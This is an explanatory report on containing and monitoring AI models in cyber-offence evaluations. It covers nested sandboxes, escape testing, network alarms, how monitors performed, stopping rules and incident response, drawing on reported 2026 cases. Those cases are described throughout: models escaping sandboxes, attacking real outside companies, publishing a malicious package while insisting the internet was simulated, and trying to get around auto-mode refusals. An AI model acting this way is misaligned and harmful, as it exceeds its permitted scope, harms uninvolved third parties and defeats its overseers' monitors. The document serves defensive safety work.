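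The vendor puts the sandbox inside a second one and runs the connection checks on the outer sandbox, with no model present. The outer sandbox should use a different kind of barrier from the inner one, so that one flaw doesn't open both. The model starts only after the outer sandbox passes the checks.

The prompt tells the model to stop and report if it escapes the inner sandbox, as Anthropic asks, and the person supervising can cut the power. The vendor can place a file containing a random code between the inner and outer sandboxes, where the model can read it only after escaping the inner one. If the code appears in the model's output, the inner barrier has failed, whatever the model reports. The vendor should also check the outer sandbox's logs, because a model might escape without finding the file or mentioning it.

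A model's failure to escape the sandbox is weak evidence of isolation if the model wasn't really trying or wasn't able. It may refuse the task because of its safety training, or give up early. As a positive control, the vendor also gives the model a second copy of the sandbox with a known weakness, such as one from SandboxEscapeBench, without saying which copy is which. If the model can't escape the weakened copy, its failure to escape the real one doesn't show that the real one is sealed.

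The model needs at least as much time as it will have in the real runs. OpenAI found that the longer its models worked on the tests in July, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox, so an afternoon of attempts is a poor guide to a 34-hour run.

The escape test also needs many attempts, and the formula for trial runs shows how many. If the model can escape in 1 attempt out of 100, the vendor needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. Even if the model never escapes in those 300 attempts, the true rate could still be close to 1%, which would mean around 100 escapes over 10,000 real runs. This estimate is pessimistic, since most real runs won't involve a determined effort to escape. But it explains why Anthropic wants partners to do this testing at length when they plan thousands of runs, and why a second barrier is worth having even when the first has never failed.

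This exercise is too large to repeat before every run, so the vendor should repeat it for each new model and after any major change to the sandbox, and rely on the connection checks in between. The large developers are trying to automate more of it. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly, and Anthropic has pre-release models try to escape its virtual machines so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. Smaller vendors may not have the staff or computing power for this, and a developer that wants its model tested in their environments could reasonably supply both.

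### What a passed check leaves unproved

A pass covers only the paths on the list. Before September 2026, a careful engineer at OpenAI might have tested every web connection and left out name lookups. Some other type of path may be missing from everyone's list today. Whenever a published incident involves a path that isn't on the vendor's list, the vendor should add it. Someone who did not build the environment should also review the list, because the builder will tend to think of the paths they have already closed.

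A connection test shows whether the model can reach only the outside hosts that the specification approves, but not what the model can do on them. For each approved host, the vendor should also try to upload a harmless file, create an account and reach another site through the host. Each attempt should fail unless the specification allows it.

Some data leaves a sealed environment by design, because the harness copies out the model's answers for a grading program or a person to open. OpenAI found its models using tricks against its automated grader, including injecting malicious code into the grader's container. If a grader has internet access, a model could get out through it, and no check from inside the environment would find that route. The grader should therefore go on the list of machines, with its own six checks, and reviewers should open the model's files on a computer without a network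 connection.

A passed check also can't rule out an undiscovered flaw or a path that opens later in the run. The vendor can reduce the second risk by repeating the connection checks while the model works, from accounts the model can't see or change, but there will still be gaps between checks.

For these reasons, the vendor should report what the test found, rather than that "the environment is isolated". In the example, the report could read: "At 14:20 on 3 March, none of the 12 machines reached the outside server through any of the six listed types of path, using any of the listed credentials. The test detected all six leaks on the open machine." The commissioning organisation can compare every part of that statement with its own server's log.

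## Watching the runs and stopping them

A connection check can be out of date an hour after it passes, so the testers also have to watch the environment while the model works. They can watch the network traffic, the model's actions and its written reasoning. When the developer and the vendor are separate companies, usually neither has access to all three.

### What each record reveals

Network traffic shows which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data it sent. It reveals little about purpose, because encryption hides the content of most web traffic. A log entry for a visit to GitHub can look much the same whether the model was reading documentation or uploading malicious code.

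The model's actions are the commands it sends and their results. The harness receives each command before it runs, so a monitor can block it. Some actions are plainly out of place. From roughly action 85 to action 560, Mythos 5 tried email providers and looked for a phone number, which a sealed exercise doesn't require. Other commands are hard to interpret, such as one that starts a script the model wrote hours earlier.

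Written reasoning can give the earliest warning of a plan. Between actions 60 and 69, Mythos 5 decided to upload a malicious package, more than 1,300 actions before it published one. At action 81 it remarked that PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet", but by the next action it had convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Only about 1% of the early Opus 4.6's reasoning raised the possibility that it might be attacking an unrelated third party. Anthropic cautions that models do not always write down everything they are thinking.

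Developers may eventually be able to monitor a model's internal activity too. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, a tool that translates this activity into words produced descriptions implying that the surroundings were real. The tool can make things up, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive, so the tool's output is not yet a sound basis for stopping a run.

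### Who should hold each record

The vendor has the network log, and the developer can record the model's actions and reasoning. Whoever runs the harness also has a copy of the actions, and has the reasoning too if the developer's interface returns it.

If each company watches only its own records, only the vendor will be looking for faults in the network, and it already believes the network is closed. The vendor should therefore send the developer a live list of every connection that crosses the outer edge of the environment, with its source machine, destination, time and run number. This discloses very little about the test questions. Both companies need to use the same run numbers and synchronised clocks. Otherwise, an engineer who sees a strange connection at 03:12 may not be able to tell which of several hundred simultaneous runs opened it.

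Anthropic asks its evaluators to monitor the model's thinking, actions, and network activity, but they can monitor the thinking only if the developer shares it. A developer that wants to keep the thinking private should monitor it itself and be able to stop the vendor's machines when the monitor raises an alarm. A public body that tests another organization's model may get none of the thinking, but it can still monitor actions and network activity if it runs the harness or requires the vendor to forward both feeds.

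A developer with its own copy of the transcripts can check a tester's claims about them. For example, METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. If the developer had those transcripts, it could repeat the scan.

Extra copies also increase the risk of theft. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. Transcripts from an unreleased model with its filters off may contain working attacks, so each company should restrict them to named staff. The list of connections is less sensitive and can go to everyone on duty.

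### An alarm on unlisted addresses

In a sealed test, a simple program can compare every outgoing connection with the list of permitted addresses and stop the run at the first mismatch, without judging whether the model meant harm. This check would have stopped Mythos 5 at about action 30. The research model had finished testing whether the internet was real by action 628 and began breaking into other machines at action 772, so the program would have stopped it at least 144 actions before the first break-in. According to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, experts told CNBC that monitoring could have detected the connection in time to stop the test.

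The alarm should take its list of permitted traffic from the specification that both companies approved, not from the firewall. The network settings in Irregular's tests permitted the traffic, so an alarm based on those settings would not have gone off. The alarm should also monitor traffic at the outer edge of the environment, because a simulated company inside it may use real-looking domain names and public addresses that would set off false alarms.

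Ordinary software can also cause false alarms, because operating systems contact update servers and time servers automatically. The vendor should turn these functions off when it builds the environment. Any it missed should appear in the firewall's log during the pre-run check.

This alarm is nearly useless in a test with open internet access, because every address is permitted. It would not have gone off during Mythos 5's activity on GitHub in UK AISI's July trial, since the model was allowed to access the site.

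A monitor for a connected test therefore has to judge conduct. Simple rules can do part of this. For example, a proxy could hold any request that creates an account, publishes a file or sends a message until a person approves it. But the proxy has to recognise such requests on thousands of websites, and some will look like ordinary browsing. If only a few hosts are approved, the alarm for unapproved addresses still works, and the vendor has to write conduct rules only for the approved hosts.

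### Telling a permitted attack from a forbidden one

The logs of hacking tests are hard to monitor because ordinary tools flag a model's legitimate attacks along with the forbidden ones. According to Irregular, the logs also hold far too much data for people to read in full, although some manual review is necessary. It says that models attack in varied and unexpected ways, and that the rare violations usually come late in a run. It adds that a test has to protect outsiders from an attacker inside the organisation, while most security systems protect the organisation itself.

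Anthropic's figures support Irregular's view of ordinary detectors. Anthropic ran the cyber classifiers from three of its released models over the transcripts of the three incidents it disclosed in July. Every classifier fired within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the model's actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. A single flag is enough to end a session, so a hacking test couldn't run under these classifiers.

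Monitoring is much easier if the monitor has the scope of the exercise, which lists the permitted targets. The monitor then only has to check whether a command's target is on the list, not whether the command is an attack. For example, guessing a password is a violation only if the machine isn't listed. Anthropic now asks evaluators to give their monitors the scope. Irregular makes a similar point, writing that monitoring must account for "the context of evaluations and the specific evaluation designs".

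Even when a monitor has been given the scope, small error rates add up over very long runs. If it wrongly flags 1% of actions, and the errors are independent, the chance that a run of 1,900 actions contains no false alarm is 0.99^1900, or about 5 in a billion. To raise a false alarm in only 1% of such runs, it can wrongly flag only about 1 action in 190,000. Comparing addresses with a list can plausibly be that accurate, but asking a language model whether each command looks suspicious probably can't. The vendor should therefore use fixed rules wherever it can and a language model only for what remains.

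### Anthropic's tests of its own monitors

Anthropic also tested whether other monitors would have caught the same three incidents. The live monitors it built in August, in response to the incidents, look for attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. When a monitor detects any of these, it blocks the command from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says these monitors catch the behaviour "reliably", but it has published neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. Because it built them after finding the incidents, they may be less effective against new kinds of failure.

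Anthropic published more detail on two older systems. The first, auto mode, is a feature of its coding product, Claude Code. It checks each action the model proposes, unless a rule already allows that action, and can refuse it. The model sees the reason for the refusal and may try something else. After three refusals in a row, the user has to decide. The second system, an offline monitor, reads transcripts after the fact. Claude Opus 4.8 makes the first pass, and a second stage filters what it flags.

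| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, actions only | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions | About 50% of actions during the attack | Caught, no rate given |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | About 50% of actions | Not reported | Nothing flagged |

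Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped two of the three attacks. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after auto mode refused an action. Mythos 5 often tried to get around the refusals, but it made only simple changes, and auto mode refused it again.

Auto mode mostly did not block the research model. Anthropic suggests that this may be because the run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise and because auto mode was instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag activity. If the instructions did contribute, telling a monitor that hacking is allowed, without saying which machines the model may hack, can make the monitor less effective. The research model scanned roughly 9,000 addresses, and a list of permitted targets would have ruled out almost all of them.

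The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 run, because the model's claims that the internet was simulated led the monitor to classify the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the share of actions the monitor flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

In the research model's case, the offline monitor caught the attack only because the model's written reasoning identified the harm. The commands and results alone raised no flags, so the monitor would have missed the attack if the reasoning had been hidden. It would be safer to run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and treat a flag from either pass as an alarm. This could nearly double the number of false alarms, which is acceptable if staff can review them all.

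Whether a monitor stops a run also depends on how many flags the stopping rule requires. One percent of nearly 1,900 actions is about 19 flags, so a rule that ended the run at the first flag might have stopped even Mythos 5. It might also end most harmless runs. Anthropic hasn't said how often the offline monitor flags harmless runs, and without that figure nobody else can choose a sensible threshold.

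Anthropic tested its own tools on its own models' transcripts, and no outsider seems to have repeated the tests. METR has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the incidents, with access to transcripts and staff, but the work was still under way in early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR also reviewed one section of the August risk report, in which Anthropic describes its offline monitoring. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call that review "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on the report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

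A vendor can do some of its own checking by running its monitor over the Mythos 5 transcript that Anthropic has published, with and without the reasoning, to see how soon the monitor fires. It should then run the monitor over several hundred hacking runs that stayed within their scope, to measure its false alarm rate. The commissioning organisation should ask for both results before the first run.

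### What reading a sample would catch

Reading a random sample of transcripts is a poor substitute for monitoring every run. Anthropic's July review found six bad runs among 141,006. If reviewers read a random fraction *f* of the transcripts and recognise every bad run they read, the formula used for trial runs gives their chance of finding at least one of the six:

1 − (1 − *f*)^6

Reading 1% of the transcripts gives about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99^6), and reading 10% gives about 47%. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read about 39% of the transcripts, or roughly 55,000.

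These figures are optimistic, because four of the six runs attacked the same company. Only one run contained the Mythos 5 attack, so a 10% sample had a 10% chance of including it. At half an hour per transcript, reading that sample would take one person about 7,000 hours, or four years of full-time work. The attack would also have ended before anyone read its transcript.

Human review is more useful when a monitoring program selects the transcripts. Someone should read every run in which a machine contacted an unlisted address or tried to. Reviewers can also test the monitor by reading a small random sample of the remaining runs. If they read 300 runs that the monitor passed and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such runs were bad. A sample this size would expose a monitor that often misses problems, but not one that misses a single run in 20,000.

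### Fifty false alarms in 5,000 runs

Suppose a vendor carries out 5,000 runs in 72 hours, and its monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of them. That makes about 50 false alarms, or one every 86 minutes on average, day and night. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to read the actions surrounding each alarm and check them against the specification, reviewing all 50 takes about 17 hours.

One reviewer at a time can handle this, but round-the-clock coverage takes nine eight-hour shifts. A second person should be on call, because runs that start together may reach their difficult stages together and set off several alarms in the same hour. A monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate would raise 500 alarms, about one every nine minutes, and keep at least three reviewers busy around the clock. A firm with about 50 employees would struggle to spare that many people, so making the monitor more accurate is a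 better first step than hiring more reviewers.

One reviewer is enough only if the monitor pauses the run before it alerts anyone. A paused run harms nobody while it waits, as long as its network is cut off too. If the monitor only sends an alert and lets the model continue, the model may do harm before the reviewer can stop it. Opus 4.7 took about 25 actions to get from finding the real company to downloading its users' email addresses. If it worked at a steady pace, that took between 7 and 25 minutes, depending on how long the run lasted, so a 20-minute review could easily have finished too late.

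Few of these alarms would be real violations. At Irregular's upper limit of 1 in 10,000, the batch would contain 0.5 bad runs on average, or about one for every 100 false alarms. A reviewer who has cleared 40 alarms in a row will expect the next one to be false too. In a similar case, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

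A vendor can require the reviewer to name the line of the specification that permits the action before letting the run continue, and to end the run if they can't find one. "Looks like normal hacking" would not be an acceptable reason to continue.

### When to stop one run and when to stop them all

The vendor and the commissioning organisation should write the stopping rules before the first run, because someone who has to invent them at three in the morning will be tempted to wait for more evidence. These rules would suit a sealed test:

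| Signal | Automatic response | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| A machine connects to an unlisted outside address | Cut the network and pause every run in the batch | The vendor repairs the fault, the full connection check passes, and both companies agree |
| The firewall blocks an attempt to do so | Pause that run | A reviewer reads the preceding actions and finds an innocent cause |
| The monitor flags an action or a piece of reasoning | Hold the command and pause that run | A reviewer names the line of the specification that permits it within an hour |
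| The target stops responding | End that run | The vendor starts a new run with a working target |
| A log or monitor stops sending data | Pause every run it covers | The data returns and someone has reviewed the gap |

A single connection to an unlisted address should pause the whole batch, because runs built from the same template probably share the open path. Anthropic says it did something similar in July, when it stopped all its hacking evaluations on the day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It says it identified the three incidents the next day.

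Pausing every run in response to less reliable signals would waste too much time. If each of the 50 false alarms in the example halted all 5,000 runs for 20 minutes, the batch would lose about 17 of its 72 hours, and the vendor would soon be under pressure to turn the monitor off.

If the reviewer confirms a violation, the run should end. In a hacking test with reduced safeguards, letting a persistent model continue gives it more chances to find a command that the monitor doesn't recognise, as Mythos 5 tried to do. Auto mode refuses the one action and lets the model carry on, which suits a programmer at the keyboard but not this kind of test.

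Stopping runs can distort the test results. The runs that set off false alarms may be the ones in which the model was most inventive, so leaving them out could make the model look less capable than it is. If the reviewer clears a run, it should continue from where it paused. If the harness can't do that, the vendor should repeat the run and report how many runs it stopped and why.

To stop a run, the vendor should first cut the network, then stop the harness from sending further commands. The vendor should freeze the machines instead of deleting them, since they hold evidence.

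The vendor should test the stopping mechanism before relying on it. An engineer can start a dummy run with no model and have one machine contact the commissioning organisation's outside server, over a path opened for the test. Both companies then time how long the network takes to close, the machines to freeze and the person on duty to answer. They should also switch off the monitor during a dummy run to check that the run pauses.

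## What to do when isolation has failed

No live monitor stopped the Claude runs that left Irregular's environments, so Anthropic discovered the failure later, in old transcripts. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a sandbox and reached Hugging Face. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests and stopped them all. It identified three incidents on 24 July, notified Irregular and the three victims on 27 July, and published its report on 30 July.

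That week included most of the steps a commissioning organisation needs to take, though not always in the best order. A better order would be this, with suggested time limits counted from the first suspicion unless the table says otherwise:

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop every run that shares the environment | Vendor, for all its clients. Each developer also cuts off its own model | Minutes |
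| Preserve the logs, machines and model version | Vendor and developer | The same hour |
| Close the path | Vendor | Before anything restarts |
| Find all affected runs | Vendor from network logs, developer from transcripts | A first list in a day, a full one in weeks |
| Warn those harmed | Whoever identifies them first | The day they are known |
| Warn the vendor's other clients | Vendor | 24 hours |
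| Publish | Developer and vendor | About a week |
| Decide when to resume | Commissioning organisation | None |

The steps overlap. Finding every affected run can take weeks, and the warnings shouldn't wait for it.

### The first day

Anthropic could stop only its own runs. Other developers were also using Irregular's environments, and only Irregular could stop their runs. Anthropic identified the incidents on a Friday and says it notified Irregular the following Monday. If another client had runs under way that weekend, those runs may still have had access to the connection. A commissioning organisation should therefore call the vendor when it stops its own runs, even if it is not yet sure what happened.

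Stopping too many tests is also safer than stopping too few. Irregular says it disabled "the affected evaluation", while Anthropic stopped every hacking test it had. Anthropic's first three incidents each involved a different scenario, so switching off one scenario could have left the others running with the same fault.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) lists collecting evidence before shutting down the activity. But if a model may be attacking an outside party, the vendor should cut the network first, since the frozen machines will keep the evidence.

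The agencies also advise organisations to keep the model's weights and the test environment for as long as investigators need them, according to The Vanguard USA. The vendor should copy the faulty settings before repairing them, so that investigators can work out which machines had the open path and since when. The developer should keep the exact version of the model, because Anthropic needed its models for the replays that overturned its first explanation.

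The vendor repairs the fault and repeats the full connection check from every machine. Closing only the route that a model used isn't enough, since the Claude models found three routes. After a sandbox escape, the vendor also reports the flaw to the maker of the software so that the maker can fix it for everyone else, as OpenAI did with the flaw its models had exploited in the Hugging Face breach.

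### What the July search missed

Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. Because there was so much text and Anthropic wanted to publish quickly, it relied on what it calls an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks through the material and decides what to follow up. This is more flexible than a program that applies the same test to every transcript, but the agent may skip some transcripts.

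The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic's wording leaves open whether the agent overlooked them or they were never among the 141,006. If they were never included, the mistake is understandable. People don't know that a setting is misconfigured, so a search limited to the runs they believe had access can miss the ones that matter most.

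Anthropic came across the missing transcripts in August, while assembling material for METR's independent investigation. It scanned them and found the January attack by the early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By then, about seven months had passed, and the victim may have known nothing about the attack.

### The search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts. The set included everything from its Frontier Red Team, the in-house group that tests models for dangerous abilities. It also included training environments, logs of subagents (helpers that a model starts to do part of a task), and many evaluations unrelated to hacking.

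The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic had found all four before the search began, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that finding them required the search.

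The search found all four known incidents, which served as a small positive control. A search that misses half of all such incidents would find all four only about 6% of the time (0.5^4), so this one probably misses fewer than half. But a search that misses one in five would still find all four about 41% of the time (0.8^4). The known incidents may also have been easier to find than unknown ones, because the people who designed the search had already studied them.

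Written reasoning like Mythos 5's could also mislead Claude as the reviewer. Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's offline monitor, which uses a Claude model too.

### Starting from the connections

Both searches began with the transcripts, which are an uncertain guide to which runs were connected. A transcript might not show that a script was contacting an outside machine in the background. Millions of other transcripts mention web addresses for innocent reasons. The vendor can find out which environments had an open connection from its own records, without reading any transcripts, so the search should start there:

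1. The vendor uses its saved settings to work out when the path opened and which templates contained it.
2. It lists every run since then that used one of those templates, for every client.
3. It marks the runs in which the network log shows a connection to an outside address.
4. The developer reads the marked transcripts in full and runs a monitor over the rest of the list.
5. The developer also scans its other transcripts for public addresses. If it finds an outside connection in a run that isn't on the list, the vendor has missed something and starts again.

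If the vendor hasn't kept its old settings, it has to treat every run as connected until something shows otherwise.

Running both searches also gives a rough estimate of how many affected runs neither has found. If the network log reveals *a* runs, the transcript scan reveals *b*, and *c* runs appear in both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *c*. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. For example, if the log reveals 12 runs and the scan reveals 10, with 8 in both, the estimated total is 15. The searches have found 14 different runs, so about one has probably not been found. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same runs, for instance because some records have been lost.

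The Next Web points out that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins when it knows about the incident, and that Anthropic's search shows how expensive it can be to find out. Few developers could afford to have a model review 9.2 million transcripts. Starting from the vendor's settings and network logs should make a search much cheaper, so developers have less excuse not to do one.

### Warning the people who were harmed

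The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the attacks. This is the best reason to warn victims quickly, since an organisation can't replace stolen passwords if it doesn't know they were stolen. Anthropic contacted the victims three days after identifying the incidents. It may have needed some of that time to work out who owned the systems, but a short first warning doesn't require a finished investigation. It was still trying to reach the third victim when it published its report, and had notified everyone affected by 9 September.

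The warning should give the times, the addresses the traffic came from, the accounts used, and what the model read, copied, changed or deleted, so that the victim can check its own logs. It should also list anything the model left behind, such as the remote-control script that Anthropic's research model planted. Platforms need the same information because they may be able to trace other victims that the tester can't see. Anthropic told the PyPI team about the malicious package and supplied technical details for identifying it.

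If a victim doesn't answer, the developer can contact the victim's hosting company or the national cybersecurity agency. The developer should report serious cases to the authorities even if the victim does answer. Google informed federal authorities as well as the three companies whose systems Gemini had entered, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*.

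The US agencies also ask organisations to voluntarily report near-misses, which National Law Review describes as events that did not become incidents but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An open path that no model used seems to qualify.

After its models breached Hugging Face, OpenAI worked with the company to investigate the attack and gave Hugging Face's staff special access to OpenAI's models to improve their defences. Smaller victims may need such help more, because they are less likely to have staff who can investigate a break-in.

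The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar complains that the agencies wrote their guidance for AI developers and left out potential victims. One of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, but he is right that the guidance is meant for organisations that train and test models. He also lists long delays, including the 84 days OpenAI took to notify Australia of a breach and the roughly four months Google took to confirm Gemini's.

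These figures count from the date of the breach, so they include both the time before anyone noticed it and the time the company then took to disclose it. Google learned of its breaches roughly two months after they happened, then waited about seven weeks to confirm them publicly.

### When each developer went public

OpenAI says that Irregular notified it on 29 July, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular. Constantin reports that Irregular has given only "late July" as the date it notified the other developers.

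| Developer | How it learned | First public statement | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Own review, 24 July | 30 July | 6 days |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | 6 days |
| Meta | From Irregular, late July | 5 August | About a week |
| Google | From Irregular, late July | 18 September | About seven weeks |

Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident on 9 September, after finding the missing transcripts in August. Its 31 August post about improving security had mentioned only the first three.

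Google's case became public when it did because the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google had decided not to announce it because the model had done no damage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google considered an announcement unnecessary because its safety checks had worked as intended. The company also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for weaknesses in an organisation's systems and report them to it. The comparison is weak because an organisation that runs a bug bounty has invited researchers to test its systems and told them what they may touch, and nobody had asked these three companies.

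Like Google's case, one involving OpenAI became public through the press. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* carries a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI did not disclose this until Reuters had reported it.

There are good reasons to wait a little before reporting. An early report may be incomplete, as Anthropic's was, and naming a victim before it has repaired its systems could attract other attackers. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations involved.

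But announcing a failure promptly can alert others to problems of their own, as it did in July. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to begin its review, and Anthropic's findings led Irregular to warn its other clients. If OpenAI had kept the Hugging Face breach private, models might have gone on using the open connection for months.

A developer can deal with both concerns by publishing in stages. The first statement should come within about a week and give the dates, the models, the vendor, the type of fault, and the number of runs and victims found so far. It doesn't need to name the victims. Details that could help an attacker, and any account of why the model acted as it did, can wait.

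A useful report would count faults, runs and victims separately, because companies count incidents differently. Irregular calls its customers' disclosures "not materially separate incidents" because they had the same underlying cause. Alan Woodward, a computer science professor at the University of Surrey, objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not make several attacks one incident. Irregular never gave a total, only words such as "a handful".

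UK AISI detected its models' unsanctioned activity on 28 July and issued a fuller report on 4 August. It named the models, gave the number of actions and the times it detected them, and promised an independent review. Its job was easier than Irregular's because it had 122 runs in one trial to examine and no customers to consult.

### An explanation that did not last

In its July report, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on operations and expressed cautious optimism, partly because the newest of the three models had stopped by itself. On 31 August, Anthropic said its preliminary investigation also pointed to two failings in the models: they reasoned in ways that protected what they already believed, and they were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. On 9 September, it withdrew the July judgment and wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed".

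Some of the new evidence came from questioning the models. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to upload the malicious package, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers, but by the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero. It admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note (27%, against 13% otherwise). When it admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it went back to claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

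SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes similar questioning of the early Opus 4.6. In 79% of its answers, the model said the machine it had attacked was built for the exercise, and in the rest it said the machine was real but still part of it. It never suggested that the machine probably belonged to an unrelated outsider.

A model's answers are therefore a poor way to find out whom it has harmed. They also do not reliably show what it believed, because Anthropic found that they changed with the wording of the question. An investigator should use logs to establish what the model did, and treat its written reasoning as one more piece of evidence. Basic facts may also need correcting. On 10 September, Anthropic corrected two details of its new assessment, including how many systems the research model had entered, and added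 a dated note explaining the changes.

The explanation also affects when testing can restart. If the only fault was in the network, closing the connection might be enough. If the models were also too ready to attack real systems, the next test needs other defences in case the network fails again.

### Conditions for starting again

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and paused its own tests more briefly. Before restarting its own tests, it introduced a live monitor, searched recent transcripts for escapes and misconfigurations, and moved the riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes.

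By 31 August, outside tests had also resumed, on condition that partners followed Anthropic's new practices. These called for a sealed and verified sandbox, an attempt to escape it, solvable tasks, a written scope and a live monitor.

These conditions address the main faults from the 2026 incidents, but none of them requires the partner to finish looking for earlier affected runs. Anthropic resumed outside testing before it had disclosed the fourth incident or completed its study of the models' behaviour. Testing can reasonably restart before anyone knows exactly why a model attacked, if the new barriers don't depend on the answer. Restarting before the search is complete is riskier, because a run not yet found might reveal another open path.

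Anthropic carried out the review, helped introduce the safeguards, and decided for itself when testing could resume. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* notes that this is normal in AI safety research, but harder to defend once the tests have affected three outside organisations.

The US agencies recommend restarting only when senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. This makes them accountable, but they may be waiting for the test results before releasing a product. They should also need approval from someone with no stake in the release date.

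A pause should last until the safeguards are ready. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments, which it told Axios was to give it time to deploy live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were to stay paused until someone had reviewed them by hand, and others until an updated monitor was ready. OpenAI committed to a fixed two-week pause in part of its training after the Hugging Face breach. A fixed period gives staff time to work on the safeguards but doesn't guarantee that they will finish.

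Before restarting tests, a vendor should be able to show that a second barrier would hold if the repaired one failed. Repairing the known fault isn't enough, as OpenAI found in July when its models got out again a day after it restarted its hacking tests.

For an outside test, the commissioning organisation could require five things before it restores the vendor's access to the model:

- The full connection check has passed, with each barrier tested separately.
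- The vendor has listed every run that used the faulty settings, and the developer has searched those transcripts.
- The known victims and the vendor's other clients have received their warnings.
- The live monitor and the stopping mechanism have worked in a dummy run.
- Both companies, and one person outside the project, have approved the restart in writing.

The vendor can then start with a few dozen runs while someone watches the network log. That is probably too few to reveal another open path, but it would show whether the alarms reach the right people and whether those people can keep up with them.

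## How far a vendor's assurances can be relied on

Several conditions for restarting a test depend on the vendor's reports, such as its list of runs that used faulty settings. A commissioning organisation can't check everything itself, so it has to decide which claims to accept and what evidence to ask for. The open connection at Irregular is a good case for comparing kinds of evidence because, according to Anthropic, neither company knew about it. Either company could have honestly said that the environment was sealed and been wrong.

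### What each kind of evidence would have shown

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it would probably have shown about the open connection |
|---|---|
| A written statement that the environment is isolated | Nothing, because Irregular believed it was |
| A completed security questionnaire | Nothing, unless a question asked for test results |
| A general security certificate | Almost certainly nothing |
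| An export of the network settings | The machines with direct internet access, if somebody compared the export with the specification. Perhaps not the route that needed a credential |
| A connection test with the customer watching | All three routes, if the test covered every machine and every credential |
| Continuous logs kept outside the environment | Every connection a model made, from January on, but only once it had made one |

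A vendor's statements and questionnaire answers record what somebody there believes. They can expose a vendor that has never thought about isolation, but not one that is sincerely mistaken. A request such as "Attach the results of your last connection test and list the machines it covered" helps a little, because the vendor can't answer it without having run a test, whereas it could answer "Do your test environments have internet access?" from memory.

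An export of the settings comes from the running system, so it can show that the vendor is mistaken about them. But the vendor still chooses which machines to export and when, and will leave out any machine it has forgotten. The export is better evidence if the customer watches it being made or picks the machines from the cloud provider's inventory.

A customer needs both a witnessed test and logs. The test doesn't depend on anyone's understanding of the settings, and the customer's own server records any connection that gets out. However, the test covers only one moment. Logs cover the rest of the time, but they record only paths that have been used, and an open path can sit unused for months.

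### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover

Companies often answer security questions with a certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company writes the description of the system that the accountant examines. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a type 2 report also covers how well they worked over several months.

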